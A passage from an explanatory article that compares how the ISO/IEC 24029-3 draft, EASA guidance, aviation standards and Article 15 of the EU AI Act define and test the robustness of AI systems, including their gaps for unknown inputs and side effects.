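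Some of the suggested measures are also questionable. ISO/IEC treat low uncertainty across a model's predictions as a sign of greater robustness. But a network can make wrong predictions with high confidence on adversarial examples, so it could score well on this measure and still be easy to attack. A detector that performs equally poorly in all weather can pass a test that measures lost performance. The draft also requires developers to measure performance first, which should expose such a detector if anyone has set a minimum.

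The ISO/IEC draft and EASA also group the tests differently. The ISO/IEC draft counts resistance to adversarial examples, noise and rare events as robustness inside the domain. EASA classes adversarial tests as tests of adverse conditions, along with those for fog and unfamiliar inputs. A company that reports good "stability" to one body may therefore need to run more tests before claiming the same to the other.

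For inputs outside the domain, the draft lets a developer aim for robustness to one alternative, such as Austrian German for a German speech recogniser, or to all of them. Either way, the assessment needs data that represent the chosen conditions, so it does not cover unknown inputs. If the system is meant to hand control to a person instead, developers can measure how well it detects unfamiliar inputs.

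### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in medical devices, education or law enforcement, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and backup or fail-safe plans can help with this. If a system keeps learning after its sale, the provider must also limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into its training.

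The article deals with adversarial examples under cybersecurity and requires measures against them where appropriate. It gives no radius, test or minimum score for either kind of robustness.

The EU postponed these duties in 2026 through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus. Matheson's *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act* (2026) gives two new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone high-risk systems, for example in education, employment and law enforcement.
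- **2 August 2028** for AI that serves as a safety component in products covered by other EU laws.

According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), systems in service before these dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

Article 15 does not apply directly to most of the examples used here. Mondaq explains that the Act relies mainly on sector laws to take up its requirements for civil aviation, motor vehicles and rail. NPA 2025-07 is meant to do this for a runway detector, and EASA presents it as its response to the chapter of the Act that contains Article 15.

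### Robust to what?

*Lost in Vagueness*, from November 2025, argues that Article 15 gives companies little direction until somebody specifies which aspect of performance has to stay stable and which changes the system has to withstand. Both depend on the system's use, its data and the type of model.

The paper compares two networks that diagnose disease from medical images. Researchers tested the kidney cancer network with six kinds of adversarial attack, each at three strengths. They trained the tuberculosis network on X-rays from a Chinese hospital and also tested it on American ones. Both tests measured how much the same performance score fell, and either could support a claim of "robustness". But a hospital that wants to use the tuberculosis network on a new group of patients would learn almost nothing from the attack tests.

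*Lost in Vagueness* proposes common standards for terms and principles, and field-specific standards that list the relevant perturbations. It also proposes a shared repository of good tests and companies' experience, because standards change more slowly than the technology.

European standards bodies are supposed to supply the missing detail. If a company follows one of their harmonised standards, authorities presume that it meets the corresponding part of the Act. The European Commission asked them for concrete, verifiable specifications, with an original deadline of April 2025. By November 2025, they expected to finish in early 2026. The Omnibus then postponed the high-risk rules, partly to give the standards bodies more time. When *Lost in Vagueness* appeared, they had adopted only part 1 of the ISO/IEC 24029 series, which is an overview.

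The draft of part 3, published a month later, addresses some of the criticism. It requires a company to document what its system should be robust to and to justify its thresholds. But the company still chooses the perturbations, so it could technically meet the requirement by testing only light fog. An authority would need enough expertise to reject that choice. Companies that follow part 3 would also get the legal presumption only once it became a harmonised standard.

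*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) makes a related complaint, that AI regulation has no verifiable risk thresholds, and cites aviation software as proof that such thresholds are possible. The comparison is only partly convincing, because the paper praises DO-178C for a strict, traceable way of developing software, which is different from a measured failure rate. That tracing also fails for neural networks.

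More precise rules that list perturbations make abnormal inputs testable, but by definition they leave out unknown ones. The vague duty to be "as resilient as possible" covers unknown inputs, and the Act's introductory text explicitly mentions unexpected situations. It is probably best to keep the general duty and add specific tests for each field, so that passing the tests does not end a company's responsibility.

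### The evidence side by side

| Property | EASA concept paper (2024) | ED-324 / ARP6983 (draft) | ISO/IEC 24029-3 (draft) | AI Act, Article 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | Tests with sensor noise and adversarial inputs; formal methods where possible | Performance at agreed thresholds; security handled separately | Share of failed tests, or probability of a violation, below a chosen threshold | Measures against adversarial examples, with no set test |
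| Global robustness: abnormal inputs | Tests in edge and corner cases, such as snow and fog | Performance at agreed thresholds | Loss of performance below a chosen threshold | Resilience to errors and faults, with no set test |
| Global robustness: unknown inputs | Out-of-distribution tests with chosen examples | No use in the most critical functions | Tests with chosen outside data; data from the field | General duty of resilience, with no set test |
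| Side effects | Coverage of the operating domain; explanations of the model | Safety assessment; limits on unintended behaviour | No test of effects beyond the system's task | No set test; Article 9 covers foreseeable risks |

None of these documents contains an agreed test for unknown inputs. The out-of-distribution tests come closest, but a tester chooses their examples, and field data arrive only after the system is in service.

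There is no agreed test for side effects either. Aviation's safety assessment can limit the harm from side effects that engineers have foreseen, and the demand for innocuity comes closest to a general requirement. An authority that wants to go further can ask what else the company measured during its tests, such as the temperature of the shared computer or the delay to other vehicles, and why it didn't measure more.
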